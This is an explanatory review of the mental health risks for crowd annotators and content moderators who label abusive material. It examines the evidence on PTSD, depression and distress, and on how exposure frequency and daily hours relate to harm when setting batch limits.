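# Protecting crowd annotators from sustained exposure to abusive content: batch limits and welfare practices

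## What labelling abusive content involves

Labelling abusive content means reading or viewing hate speech, threats, harassment, graphic images and other distressing material, and assigning each piece to a category. Developers use the labels to build and check automated systems. Much of the work goes to crowd annotators, who are paid through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, usually by the task and without an employment contract. The researcher or company that posts and pays for the tasks is called the requester.

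The most familiar use of these labels is to build a moderation classifier, a program that flags posts that may break a site's rules. Developers train it on posts that people have labelled, then test it on other labelled posts. Language models can now label posts too, but requesters still want human labels to check theirs against. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, 34 MTurk workers labelled a small subset of the posts, about 88 each, under the same instructions as the models.

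Chatbots have added to the demand for this labelling. *SimBench* (2025) includes a dataset called DICES, built from 990 adversarial conversations between people and a chatbot. Its 173 raters, in the United States and India, judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), other raters looked at AI-generated images beside the prompts that produced them and judged whether each image was harmful.

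In red teaming, a tester tries to provoke an AI model into harmful output, records the output and how harmful it could be, and starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) stresses that red-teamers have to invent the provocation themselves, often by role-playing with the model, whereas moderators review content made by others. The output also needs labelling, and there is too much of it for small in-house teams. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described "a massive, third-party team" hired solely for compliance review.

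Annotators also encounter abusive material that nobody was looking for. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) calls this unsought harmful content and points out that people are less likely to have prepared for it. Ordinary chatbot traffic is a plausible source. According to leaked documents described in Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and those prompts can contain sensitive personal information. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of workers who must sort and annotate material so that a system can learn to write autopsy reports.

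### From a post to a label

For *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) collected 305,235 tweets by 15 American public figures. Labelling all of them would have taken too much time and money, and a random sample would have contained very little hate speech, so they ran a classifier over the collection first. They selected every tweet that the classifier marked as harmful and an equal number that it marked as harmless, which left 20,327 tweets to label. This selection makes sense for the dataset, but it also means that annotators see a higher proportion of abusive tweets than an ordinary reader of those accounts would.

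Links, identifying details, images and videos were then removed from the tweet. Workers on MTurk saw the remaining text with definitions and examples of three categories: hate, abuse and neutral. Only workers in four English-speaking countries who had completed at least 5,000 tasks, with a 98% approval rate, could take part. Each tweet received eight judgements, where a judgement is one person's label on one item.

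Yuan and Rizoiu decided each tweet's label by a two-stage vote. They first compared the neutral votes with the abuse and hate votes combined, and counted a tie as not neutral. If the tweet was not neutral, they then compared abuse with hate, and counted a tie as abuse. Suppose three workers chose neutral, two chose abuse and three chose hate. A plain count would give a tie between neutral and hate, even though five of the eight workers found the tweet objectionable. The two-stage vote labels it hate, because neutral loses three to five and abuse then loses two to three. Yuan and Rizoiu also looked for workers who labelled at random or always picked the same category, blocked them and had their work redone. The final dataset held 17,963 neutral tweets, 1,422 abusive ones and 942 hateful ones.

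Eight judgements on each of 20,327 tweets make 162,616 judgements, or about 357 for each of the 456 workers. Of the total, 18,912 were on tweets that ended up labelled as abuse or hate, about 41 per worker. Many workers labelled only a few tweets, so others must have labelled far more than these averages. The averages also leave out work that was done twice.

The workers agreed so little that paying eight of them to read each tweet was reasonable. Most of the tweets finally labelled harmful had been judged harmful by only four of the eight workers, so the tie-break decided them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.06 before bad workers were removed and 0.12 afterwards. Yuan and Rizoiu warn that alpha comes out low when many workers share few items, but agreement was weak even allowing for that.

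The textbook reason for having several people label each item is that a majority vote is more accurate than one person's judgement. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. These assumptions often fail for hate speech, because annotators may misread the same irony in the same way and many items have no agreed right answer. Some requesters therefore collect many judgements to record the disagreement. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses one hate speech dataset with about four annotators per text and one toxicity dataset with about six, and models how different people judge based on their age, politics and other traits. In *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for elderly users, 20 people judged each item. Each participant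 judged 66 or 67 items, about half of which were unsafe by design.

Quality checks can add more reading. Annotators usually receive their items in batches, which they submit as one unit of work. In the large hate speech project behind *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the researchers planted four known positive examples in each batch. This is a sensible test of attention, but if the annotator missed the planted examples, the whole batch had to be read and labelled again.

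### Crowd annotators and content moderators

A content moderator is employed or contracted to decide whether users' posts may stay on a platform. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes how existing staff once did this alongside their other work, until the volume of posts required a specialised department. A department has managers and colleagues, and it can have a clinic. Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, and could ask how often they used the wellbeing service at work and whether its staff understood the pressure of the job.

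A crowd annotator would have no answer to most of those questions. Annotators on the large platforms take tasks from many requesters, work alone and have no manager in the usual sense. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) notes that they are less likely to have access to a human resources department or a mental health service, and that they have little recourse after emotional harm. They may also have another job. Of the six Prolific annotators who labelled TikTok comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), three worked full time and one part time. A requester normally has no way of knowing what else an annotator labelled that day.

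Some arrangements fall in between. For *SURE* (2026), an AI safety dataset, the researchers hired crowd workers through a data company and told it to warn the workers about harmful content. The company managed the workers and did not have to pass on their characteristics to the researchers. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. About 86% worked from home at least part of the time, and only a little over half belonged to a team.

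The distinction between moderators and annotators matters because most of the health research concerns moderators. Qian and colleagues complain that work on how organisations can support people exposed to such content concentrates on full-time moderators with formal contracts. Findings about how people react to a video of torture probably apply to crowd annotators who watch the same video, but findings about a workplace counselling programme may not, since crowd annotators have no workplace. Gauthier and colleagues compared moderators with a group that included "data labelers", but they defined those labellers as people who did *not* expect distressing content, so their results are not direct evidence about annotators of hate speech.

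### The clinical terms

SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014) reproduces the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. The person must have at least one symptom of intrusion, one of avoidance, two negative changes in thinking or mood, and two signs of heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or an exaggerated startle response. The symptoms must last more than a month, cause significant distress or impairment, and not result from a substance or another illness.

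None of this counts unless the person has been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Exposure can mean living through the event, witnessing it in person or learning that it happened to a close relative or friend. The fourth kind is repeated or extreme exposure to "aversive details" of such events, and the manual's examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly face details of child abuse. For this fourth kind, exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is work related. *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Epocrates, 2024) shows that the revised edition keeps this restriction.

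A user who comes across a filmed killing cannot meet the exposure condition for PTSD by watching it, but a moderator who repeatedly reviews such films for work can. Paid crowd annotation would seem to qualify too, because the note refers to work and does not mention employment, although the manual gives no example close to it. The material is a bigger obstacle. Racist insults are not details of death, serious injury or sexual violence, so a person who labels nothing else may have no qualifying exposure. That person can still become depressed, anxious or unable to sleep, and a study that measured only PTSD could miss much of the harm in text labelling.

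Intrusion is the symptom that comes up most often in this field. It is an unwanted memory or image of something seen that comes back to mind, either because something prompts it or "out of nowhere", in the words of the definition Gauthier and colleagues gave their participants. A person can have intrusions without having PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who had both. She was 35, had no psychiatric history, and had spent five years moderating material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. She had daily panic attacks, intrusive images and vivid nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety and also avoided him. Therapy and medication helped only partly. This single case illustrates the symptoms but cannot show how common such an outcome is.

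Secondary traumatic stress means symptoms like those of PTSD that come from exposure to other people's suffering. Henderson, Jewell and colleagues (2024), in *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, treat it as an index of stress that typically falls short of PTSD itself. It is usually measured with a 17-item questionnaire. The concept was developed for therapists and others who want to help the traumatised people they work with. Annotators have no clients and cannot help the people in the images, so applying the term to them extends its original use.

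Burnout has a different cause. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and does not class it as a medical condition. It involves exhaustion, detachment from or cynicism about the job, and reduced effectiveness. People who label harmless content can also burn out. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* reviews research on child abuse investigators, forensic interviewers and similar professions. That research attributes secondary trauma to the material and burnout to caseloads and deadlines. If the same holds for annotators, blurring images may help with secondary trauma but not with burnout from an excessive work rate.

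### Questionnaire scores and diagnoses

Most studies of moderators measure illness with a questionnaire and count the people who score above a cutoff. Questionnaires are quicker than clinical interviews. Health.mil's *Assessment for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) recommends a PTSD checklist for tracking symptoms and structured clinical interviews for diagnosis. The checklist takes five to ten minutes, while one of the interviews takes 45 to 60. The guidance also warns that no cutoff should be the sole basis for a diagnosis. Researchers can use a questionnaire to detect poor sleep and low mood, but not to determine what caused them.

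The size of the error depends on how many people are really ill. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a large meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. At the usual cutoff of 10 points, the questionnaire correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, it would flag 85 who are depressed and 135 who are not. A researcher who reports the share above the cutoff would therefore report 22% when the true figure is 10%. If 400 of the 1,000 were depressed, the reported figure would be 43%, close to the true 40%. Köse and colleagues say this method usually overstates prevalence by two to three times where the illness is uncommon. They also found that accuracy figures from diagnostic studies may not apply well to general population surveys.

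Gauthier and colleagues assessed 19 American moderators using both a PTSD questionnaire and interviews. Five scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, but trained interviewers, whose ratings were reviewed by a clinical team, found PTSD in one. The sample is too small for either number to be a reliable estimate, but the gap between them is a good reason to check how researchers arrived at any alarming percentage. The other four moderators had still reported substantial symptoms, which should not be ignored.

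### Why projects cap exposure

An exposure cap limits how many abusive items one annotator may label, or how long they may spend on them, in a session, a day or a whole project. One reason for a cap is to protect annotators' health. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) lists a session cap among its protections against disturbing material for raters who checked synthetic text for AI safety training, along with a content warning, the right to skip or stop, and a pointer to counselling.

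The other reason for batch limits is that tired people label badly. *MASCOT* (2026), a study of companion chatbots with little or no abusive content, limited each Prolific rater to comparing ten pairs of conversations, solely to reduce fatigue. The limit needed to prevent fatigue need not be the same as the limit needed to prevent harm. Several hundred harmless posts may tire an annotator enough to spoil the labels without doing any other harm, while a few videos of torture could do lasting harm well before accuracy drops.

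## What studies of moderators and labellers have found about harm

Surveys have estimated that anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of content moderators have poor mental health. Much of that variation comes from differences in who responded and what the researchers counted as poor mental health. Very little of the evidence comes from people who label text and are paid by the task.

### Probable PTSD and depression

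The most detailed clinical figures come from Gauthier and colleagues. For their first study, they emailed moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines through contractors, explained that the survey would cover mental health, and paid $50 for completing it. The 166 people in the final sample were 28 years old on average and spent about three hours a day on distressing material. Two-thirds had moderated content involving physical or sexual abuse of children.

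Nearly half of participants (48.5%) reached the usual cutoff on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. About 69% had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, and 18% drank at a hazardous level. Participants recalled an average of 13 intrusive memories of work from the previous two weeks.

Of the 166 moderators, 43 (25.9%) had probable PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues also report a rate of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 moderators who reported a trauma of the kind that the diagnosis requires. In one passage they mistakenly apply this higher rate to the whole sample. The 25.9% rate is the correct measure of how common probable PTSD was among these moderators.

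That figure may be too high because the questionnaire covers traumas from a person's whole life, so a moderator with symptoms from a car crash would count. It may also be too low. The published averages are only possible if everyone who reported no trauma received a score of zero, and some of those people may have had symptoms from work without thinking of moderation as a trauma.

The second study, around Seattle, used both questionnaires and interviews to compare the 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and technology support workers.

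| Number of people with | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 5 | 4 |
| PTSD (interview) | 1 | 0 |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 8 | 8 |
| Any current mood disorder (interview) | 3 | 0 |
| Major depression at some point in life (interview) | 11 | 7 |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms (questionnaire) | 17 | 13 |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 2 | 10 |

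(For probable PTSD in the comparison group, Gauthier and colleagues print five people beside a rate of 15.4%, but 15.4% of 26 is four.)

The questionnaire identified five cases of PTSD among the moderators, but only one remained after interviews. This is probably because a high total score is enough to count as a case on the questionnaire, whereas an interviewer checks that the person has the required kinds of symptom and that the symptoms relate to a qualifying event. One case among 19 people is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 26%.

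Questionnaire and interview results show a similar gap for depression. Köse and colleagues cite 85% accuracy for the PHQ-9 questionnaire. At that accuracy, the 42% who screened positive would imply a true rate of about 39%, but the interviewers found a current mood disorder of any kind in only 16%. Nobody interviewed the 166 international moderators, so their 48.5% could also be well above the true rate.

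Gauthier and colleagues point out that depression was far more common among their moderators than in the general population, where estimates range from 2.2% to 10.4%. But 31% of the comparison workers, who were not expecting to see anything distressing, passed the same cutoff for depression. Abusive material therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the American moderators and the general population.

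The paper's most striking claim is that the American moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. Three moderators had one, and no comparison workers did. A ratio can't be calculated with zero as the denominator, so the figure must include some adjustment. It is also very sensitive to single cases. If one comparison worker had had a mood disorder, the ratio would have been about four. Chance could also explain the difference, because if three cases fell at random among these 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

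Interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as far more severe in the moderators than in the comparison workers, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Much of this difference seems to result from the rules of the interview. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and asked specifically about traumatic material at work. All 19 moderators had seen such material, but only one comparison worker had, and the averages imply that the other 25 scored zero. On the questionnaire, where people could report any trauma, the two groups did not differ significantly.

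The comparison group drank more than the moderators, the opposite of what would be expected if distressing work led people to drink. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that customer support workers may not be an ideal comparison group because their work is also stressful. If so, the study could understate how much worse moderators fare than people in calmer jobs. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in drinking, physical symptoms or mood disorders, but three of the 18 remaining moderators had problematic cannabis use and none of the comparison workers did.

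### Surveys of general distress

Three other surveys used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. For the earliest, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues advertised through professional networks and social media and encouraged moderators to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the respondents, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level that usually goes with clinical depression.

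Nobody knows how many moderators saw that survey, so its response rate can't be calculated. People the work had hurt may have been more likely to answer. Because the survey was anonymous and open, some respondents may never have been moderators.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco tried to fix these problems by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where 80% of the moderators responded. This time 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress and 33.75% scored 13 or more. A ten-point drop would be expected if self-selection had inflated the earlier result, but it doesn't prove this, because the company's moderators were also younger, more often male, newer to the job and mostly in Asia, whereas Europeans had been the largest group before.

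The high response rate does not remove every selection problem, because the company's own trust and safety staff sent out the link and nobody who had already quit could answer. Of those who did answer, 44% said they came across distressing content less than once a month or never. Contrary to the usual picture of moderation, half of the 89 people who had moved into the job from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco think a wellbeing service designed for the moderators might explain the improvement.

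In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on TikTok or Meta's platforms. They found that 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 24.4% in Spence and DeMarco's moderate-to-severe group. The gap is even larger than these figures suggest. Spence and DeMarco divided their whole sample into healthy, low-to-mild and moderate-to-severe groups, so their top group must include people with moderate scores. Abdelkadir and colleagues counted moderate distress as a separate, lower band, which the 55% excludes.

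The researchers recruited respondents by circulating flyers in online groups for African moderators, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. Moderators with grievances are probably over-represented in such groups, but non-disclosure agreements may have kept away others with equally bad experiences. Respondents also faced serious problems besides the content. In interviews, some described expired work permits that left them afraid of the police, and counsellors who told managers what they had heard in confidence. The 55% figure reflects all of this, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of abusive material alone.

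Sources also disagree about the average score in the general population. Spence and DeMarco cite 4.7, which makes the moderators at their company, who averaged 10.7, look very distressed. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9, which makes the same moderators look almost ordinary. Until it is clear which average is right, comparing surveys that used the same cutoffs is safer than comparing moderators with the public.

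### Interviews and the Kenyan diagnoses

Spence and Bifulco (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, report interviews with 11 people from eight countries who moderated child sexual abuse material. Some said at first that the job had not affected them, but all of them gave examples of difficulties when the interviewers probed further. Images from work came back to some during sex with their partners. Some avoided children, and others slept badly or had nightmares. One moderator said the world now looked "a little bit less colourful".

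The researchers recruited these people through social media, existing contacts and referrals from other participants, and asked no diagnostic questions. The interviews are good evidence of what harm can look like, but they cannot show how common it is. An interviewer who keeps asking about bad effects is also likely to hear of some.

The largest set of medical findings comes from Kenya. Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 Facebook moderators there had been diagnosed with severe PTSD caused by the content they had viewed. So many formal diagnoses suggest that severe illness among moderators is not rare.

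The 140 diagnoses do not give a rate of illness, however, because that depends on the size of the workforce. They would be 70% of a workforce of 200 but 7% of a workforce of 2,000. The diagnoses were also made during litigation. Moderators who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit than those who are well, and claimants have something to gain from a diagnosis. The diagnoses may still be correct, but the claimants cannot be treated as representative of moderators in general. Some of them may also be among the 49 former Meta moderators in the African survey, so the two sources may not be independent.

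### Whether the work caused the illness

None of these researchers measured moderators' mental health before the moderators started the job. Gauthier and colleagues found that 11 of their 19 American moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 comparison workers. Some of those episodes may have come before the job. People with a history of depression might also be more likely to become moderators, for reasons unrelated to the content.

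Following people over time helps only if researchers account for how ill they were at the start. Gauthier and colleagues report that negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", predicted depression three months later, but their analysis does not appear to have adjusted for depression at the first assessment. The result may therefore mean little more than that people who were already depressed had negative thoughts and often remained depressed.

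Surveys of current staff can also miss harm if the worst affected leave. Among the TikTok moderators in Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey, 47% of those who had left were in the top two bands of distress, compared with 32% of those still working. The harm may last after the job ends, or distress may lead people to quit. Unemployment probably contributes too, since former moderators who had found other work were less distressed than those who had not.

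The content of moderators' symptoms is better evidence that the work caused them than their rates are. Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues describe a patient who feared for her son, and it is hard to see where that fear came from if not from the paedophilic material she had moderated. Counts of intrusive memories are weaker evidence, because they would presumably also include an unwanted memory of an angry customer. At the first assessment, Gauthier and colleagues' comparison workers reported about as many work-related intrusions as the moderators did, although the moderators found their worst ones more distressing.

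### What carries over to people who label text

Most of the people in these studies moderated as a regular job, and many of them saw images and videos of abuse. An annotator who labels tweets now and then has far less exposure. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 MTurk workers to label 30 tweets each for misogynistic hate speech. About 11 of the 30 tweets were hateful, and at 14 or 15 seconds a tweet, the labelling took a little over seven minutes. At that pace, the 357 judgements that the average worker made for Yuan and Rizoiu would take about an hour and a half, which is half the time the international moderators spent on distressing material in a day.

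These are figures for single projects. Someone who labels hate speech for several requesters all week could approach a moderator's hours.

The type of material matters as well as the time spent on it. Insults alone may not count as qualifying exposure for PTSD, so the PTSD rates above do not apply to people who label only insults. The distress scores are a better guide for this group. Spence and DeMarco's scores are probably the most relevant, since 77% of their moderators saw hate speech, but about a third also saw child sexual abuse material, and the published rates do not separate those moderators from the rest.

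Moderators disagree about how harmful text is compared with images. One moderator in Spence and Bifulco's study thought that bullying and election misinformation were less traumatising than other material, and had seen fewer colleagues leave those queues. Others found text more disturbing than images. Spence and Bifulco also quote a hate speech moderator from an earlier study by Jereza, who said that "images and words would flash across my brain". This moderator began to scan white men's tattoos for hate symbols in public, and hated doing it. Hate speech can therefore also lead to intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, although this moderator had evidently seen pictures as well as text.

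*Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (Al Emadi and Zaghouani, 2024) concludes that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms annotators mentally and physically, but the studies it relies on are largely about moderators and other professions. For example, it cites a survey of trauma therapists for the link between annotation and symptoms of PTSD. Al Emadi and Zaghouani, who have labelled hate speech themselves, had hoped to interview and survey other annotators, but they ran out of time to obtain ethics approval and reviewed the literature instead. Their conclusion may well be true, but it is uncertain whether findings about other workers apply to annotators, as they assume.

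Al Emadi and Zaghouani also argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators, because they must examine each item carefully enough to choose among several labels. Their source is a blog post from Toloka, a data-labelling company. Reported decision times don't offer much support for this argument. Spence and DeMarco say that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, and Hettiachchi and colleagues' annotators took about 15 seconds a tweet even with six categories to choose from. Some labelling schemes are much more elaborate, and the argument may hold for them.

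Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine MTurk workers about how they approached such tasks, but did not measure anyone's health. One woman, who had been doing crowd work for less than a year, had labelled hate speech on earlier projects. She would keep going on other tasks, but with hate speech she had to leave her computer every 30 minutes or so, because she found the work exhausting even when she could stay emotionally detached. This is one person's account, and it describes fatigue, not illness. Unlike the illness rates above, though, it comes from a crowd annotator.

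## How health and label quality change with the amount of exposure

An exposure cap protects people only if less exposure means less harm. The best evidence for this comes from surveys of moderators and journalists, in which people who see distressing material every day report more symptoms than people who see it occasionally. There is much weaker evidence that each extra hour in a day adds to the harm. The surveys did not cover crowd annotators, but experiments with crowd annotators show that their labels can shift during a task.

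### Daily and occasional exposure

In Spence and DeMarco's survey of a single company, 46 moderators said they saw content they found distressing daily, 43 weekly or monthly, and 71 less often or never. The researchers compared the groups' scores on the CORE-10 distress questionnaire (0 to 40) and a secondary trauma questionnaire (17 to 85), adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job.

The group exposed daily scored 4.49 points higher for distress than the group exposed weekly or monthly, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) of 0.59 to 8.38. It scored 4.68 points higher than the group with rarer exposure (1.09 to 8.27). For secondary trauma, the gaps were 8.68 points (2.49 to 14.87) and 8.90 points (3.19 to 14.60). These differences are substantial, at 0.6 to 0.75 of a standard deviation. By subtraction, the two less exposed groups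 differed by only about 0.2 points on either questionnaire.

Both surveys support the view that daily exposure is worse than rare exposure, but they are inconsistent about what happens in between. The pattern above looks like a threshold somewhere between weekly and daily exposure, which would be useful for setting a cap. The earlier open survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, does not support that threshold. Moderators with daily exposure scored 3.35 points higher for distress than those who saw distressing content less than monthly (0.60 to 6.10), and the middle group scored 2.12 points higher (−0.61 to 4.86), which puts it closer to the daily group.

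In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 16 of the 46 moderators with daily exposure had healthy or low distress scores, compared with 75 of the other 114. Neither survey found a link between exposure and general wellbeing, which the researchers measured separately from distress.

A weakness of Spence and DeMarco's exposure measure is that it depends on what each moderator finds distressing. A moderator who is already depressed may find something distressing every day in a queue where a colleague rarely does. Some of the link between exposure and distress could come from that difference in perception. The earlier survey tried to avoid the problem by defining distressing content as something "the average person might find upsetting", but respondents still had to judge what an average person would feel.

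In the earlier survey, the gap in distress between daily and rare exposure fell from 3.35 points to 1.07 (−1.41 to 3.55) after adjustment for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. The gap in secondary trauma fell from 6.26 to 1.74 (−3.28 to 6.76). Neither remaining gap was statistically significant. These three working conditions explained about 23 percentage points of the variation in distress, compared with 3 for exposure.

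The researchers conclude that colleagues and feedback soften the effect of exposure. Their analysis doesn't quite test this, because it doesn't compare the effect on supported and unsupported moderators. Employers who assign the worst material may also offer less support. The researchers acknowledge that guilt about breaks could be a result of distress, in which case adjusting for it would hide part of the harm. The interval around the smaller estimate also still includes the original 3.35.

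In the earlier survey, moderators' distress had no clear relationship with their time in the job. If harm built up with every month of exposure, long-serving moderators should have been worse off, but those who coped badly may have left. The result is therefore poor evidence against capping a person's total exposure over a project.

### Hours per day

Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators how many hours of a typical day they spent on potentially distressing content. They then estimated how much symptom scores rose with each extra hour. The PTSD analyses covered only people who had reported a qualifying trauma.

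| Sample and outcome | Change in score per extra hour a day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International, PTSD symptoms (90 people) | 0.64 | −0.64 to 1.91 |
| International, depression (166 people) | 0.27 | −0.12 to 0.65 |
| United States, PTSD symptoms (35 people) | 0.32 | −1.66 to 2.28 |
| United States, depression (45 people) | 0.32 | −0.23 to 0.86 |

None of these results is statistically significant, but they do not rule out harm from long hours. All four estimates are above zero, and the intervals include effects large enough to matter. In the international sample, four extra hours a day would add 2.6 points to the PTSD score and 1.1 points to the depression score at the best estimate, or 7.6 and 2.6 points at the upper limit. Those upper limits are a little under half a standard deviation, about two-thirds of the gap Spence and DeMarco found between daily and less frequent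 exposure.

Limited variation in hours may have hidden an effect. The most common answer was two hours a day in the international sample and three in the American one. Gauthier and colleagues say that participants typically worked around four hours or less on such content, and suspect that employers were already limiting the time. If harm rises steeply only after six hours, a sample with few people working that long would not show it.

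This explanation fits the international sample better than the American one. The American moderators averaged 4.7 hours, but the analysis also included data labellers and support workers, who spent far less time on distressing material, so hours varied more. The main problem with the American sample was its size, since 45 people are too few for a precise estimate.

The control variables could also have hidden an effect of long hours. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the number of intrusive memories from work and for how distressing the worst one was. If long hours cause harm by making these memories worse, the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate for hours. In the international sample, each extra point of intrusion distress, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 4.93 more points on the PTSD questionnaire. If an extra hour a day raised intrusion distress by 0.2 points,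 it would add about one point to the PTSD score, and the estimate of 0.64 for hours would include none of that increase. An analysis without the intrusion measures would better estimate the total effect of hours.

Gauthier and colleagues interpret their findings as a "conditional dose effect". They suggest that when everyone works within a narrow range, such as two to four hours a day, differences in team support, supervision, autonomy and distress from intrusions matter more than differences in hours. Hours might have a stronger effect when days are longer. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. To test it, they would need to study participants with a wider range of hours and check whether an extra hour does more harm in a badly run workplace than in a good one. They still recommend limiting daily time on distressing content.

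Several other measures were much more strongly linked to symptoms than hours were. Across the four analyses, an increase of one standard deviation in hours was associated with an increase of 0.06 to 0.17 standard deviations in symptoms, compared with 0.39 to 0.74 for negative automatic thoughts and 0.27 to 0.55 for perceived stress. Avoidant coping was also associated with more symptoms, and moderators who thought their workplace took wellness less seriously were more depressed.

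Gauthier and colleagues analyzed working conditions, personal traits, and stress and coping separately, so they never compared hours directly with negative thoughts or stress. Negative thoughts and intrusions also overlap with the symptoms they are supposed to predict, so strong links are almost inevitable. An employer can change hours much more easily than an employee's habits of thought, so hours could matter more for project design even if their effect is weaker.

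The results on hours and frequency are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues studied only moderators who did this work at least six hours a week, and these moderators spent an average of three to five hours a day on distressing material. Most of them would probably have been in Spence and DeMarco's daily group. Moving from occasional to daily exposure could do considerable harm even if moving from two hours a day to four adds little.

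*It matters what you see* did find a relationship, across a much wider range of hours. It describes a survey of 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States after the Boston Marathon bombings. The more hours a day people had spent on media coverage in the week after the bombings, the more symptoms of acute stress they reported. Six or more hours a day of coverage was a stronger predictor of acute stress than having been at the site of the bombings or in Boston that day.

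However, frightened people may have sought out more coverage, so some of the relationship could be due to stress increasing the hours of exposure. The coverage also included radio and newspapers, and the respondents were members of the public following a single event. The survey provides some evidence that the number of hours can matter, but requesters cannot use it to determine how many hours are safe.

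### Frequency against duration

The most direct comparison of frequency with duration comes from newsrooms. Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014), in *Witnessing images of extreme violence*, studied 116 journalists at three international news organisations who worked with uncensored photos and videos sent in by the public. Those who viewed violent images daily had higher scores for depression, anxiety, physical complaints and all three groups of PTSD symptoms measured (re-experiencing, avoidance and arousal). The duration of exposure per shift predicted only re-experiencing.

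The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, interprets this result to mean that the number of shifts spent on this material mattered more than the length of each shift. If so, an annotator who spends ten hours a week on violent videos might find two five-hour days easier than five two-hour days. A cap on session length alone would forbid the two long days but allow the five short ones.

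Feinstein and colleagues surveyed different journalists rather than putting the same journalists on different schedules, so their survey alone is limited evidence about the effects of a schedule. Those who viewed violent images every day may have been specialists with different duties, and they probably saw more violent material in total. The researchers say that the findings need replication. The effect of shift length on intrusion also matters, because intrusions are so common among moderators.

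### Severity and speed

Hours and frequency don't measure how bad the material is. In a survey question about time spent on distressing content, an hour of insults counts the same as an hour of torture videos. In Natalee Seely's 2019 survey of 254 American newspaper journalists, as summarised by The Journalist's Resource, PTSD symptoms were more severe among those whose trauma coverage was more frequent and more intense. This supports counting severity as part of the amount of exposure. But reporters interview victims and visit scenes, so the effect may differ in size for people who only see the material on a screen.

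*Trauma behind the algorithm*, an analysis of work with violent content, considers the speed of exposure as well as its duration and accumulation. It argues that these three factors set data workers apart from detectives, doctors and others who look at violent images. It quotes a worker from a news report about nine-hour days with monitored screen time: "I cannot blink". The analysis relies on testimony, so it gives a reason to measure speed but does not estimate its effect.

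A time limit could increase the number of violent images that annotators see in a sitting if they are paid for each image. An annotator with a one-hour limit can then earn more only by looking at more images in that hour. An annotator with a limit of 100 images can take as long as they like, unless the pay gives them a reason to hurry.

### Spaced and massed viewing

People usually remember material for longer when they study it in sessions spread over time than when they study it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Breaking exposure into short sessions might therefore hurt annotators who are trying to forget what they saw, even though it seems like the cautious choice.

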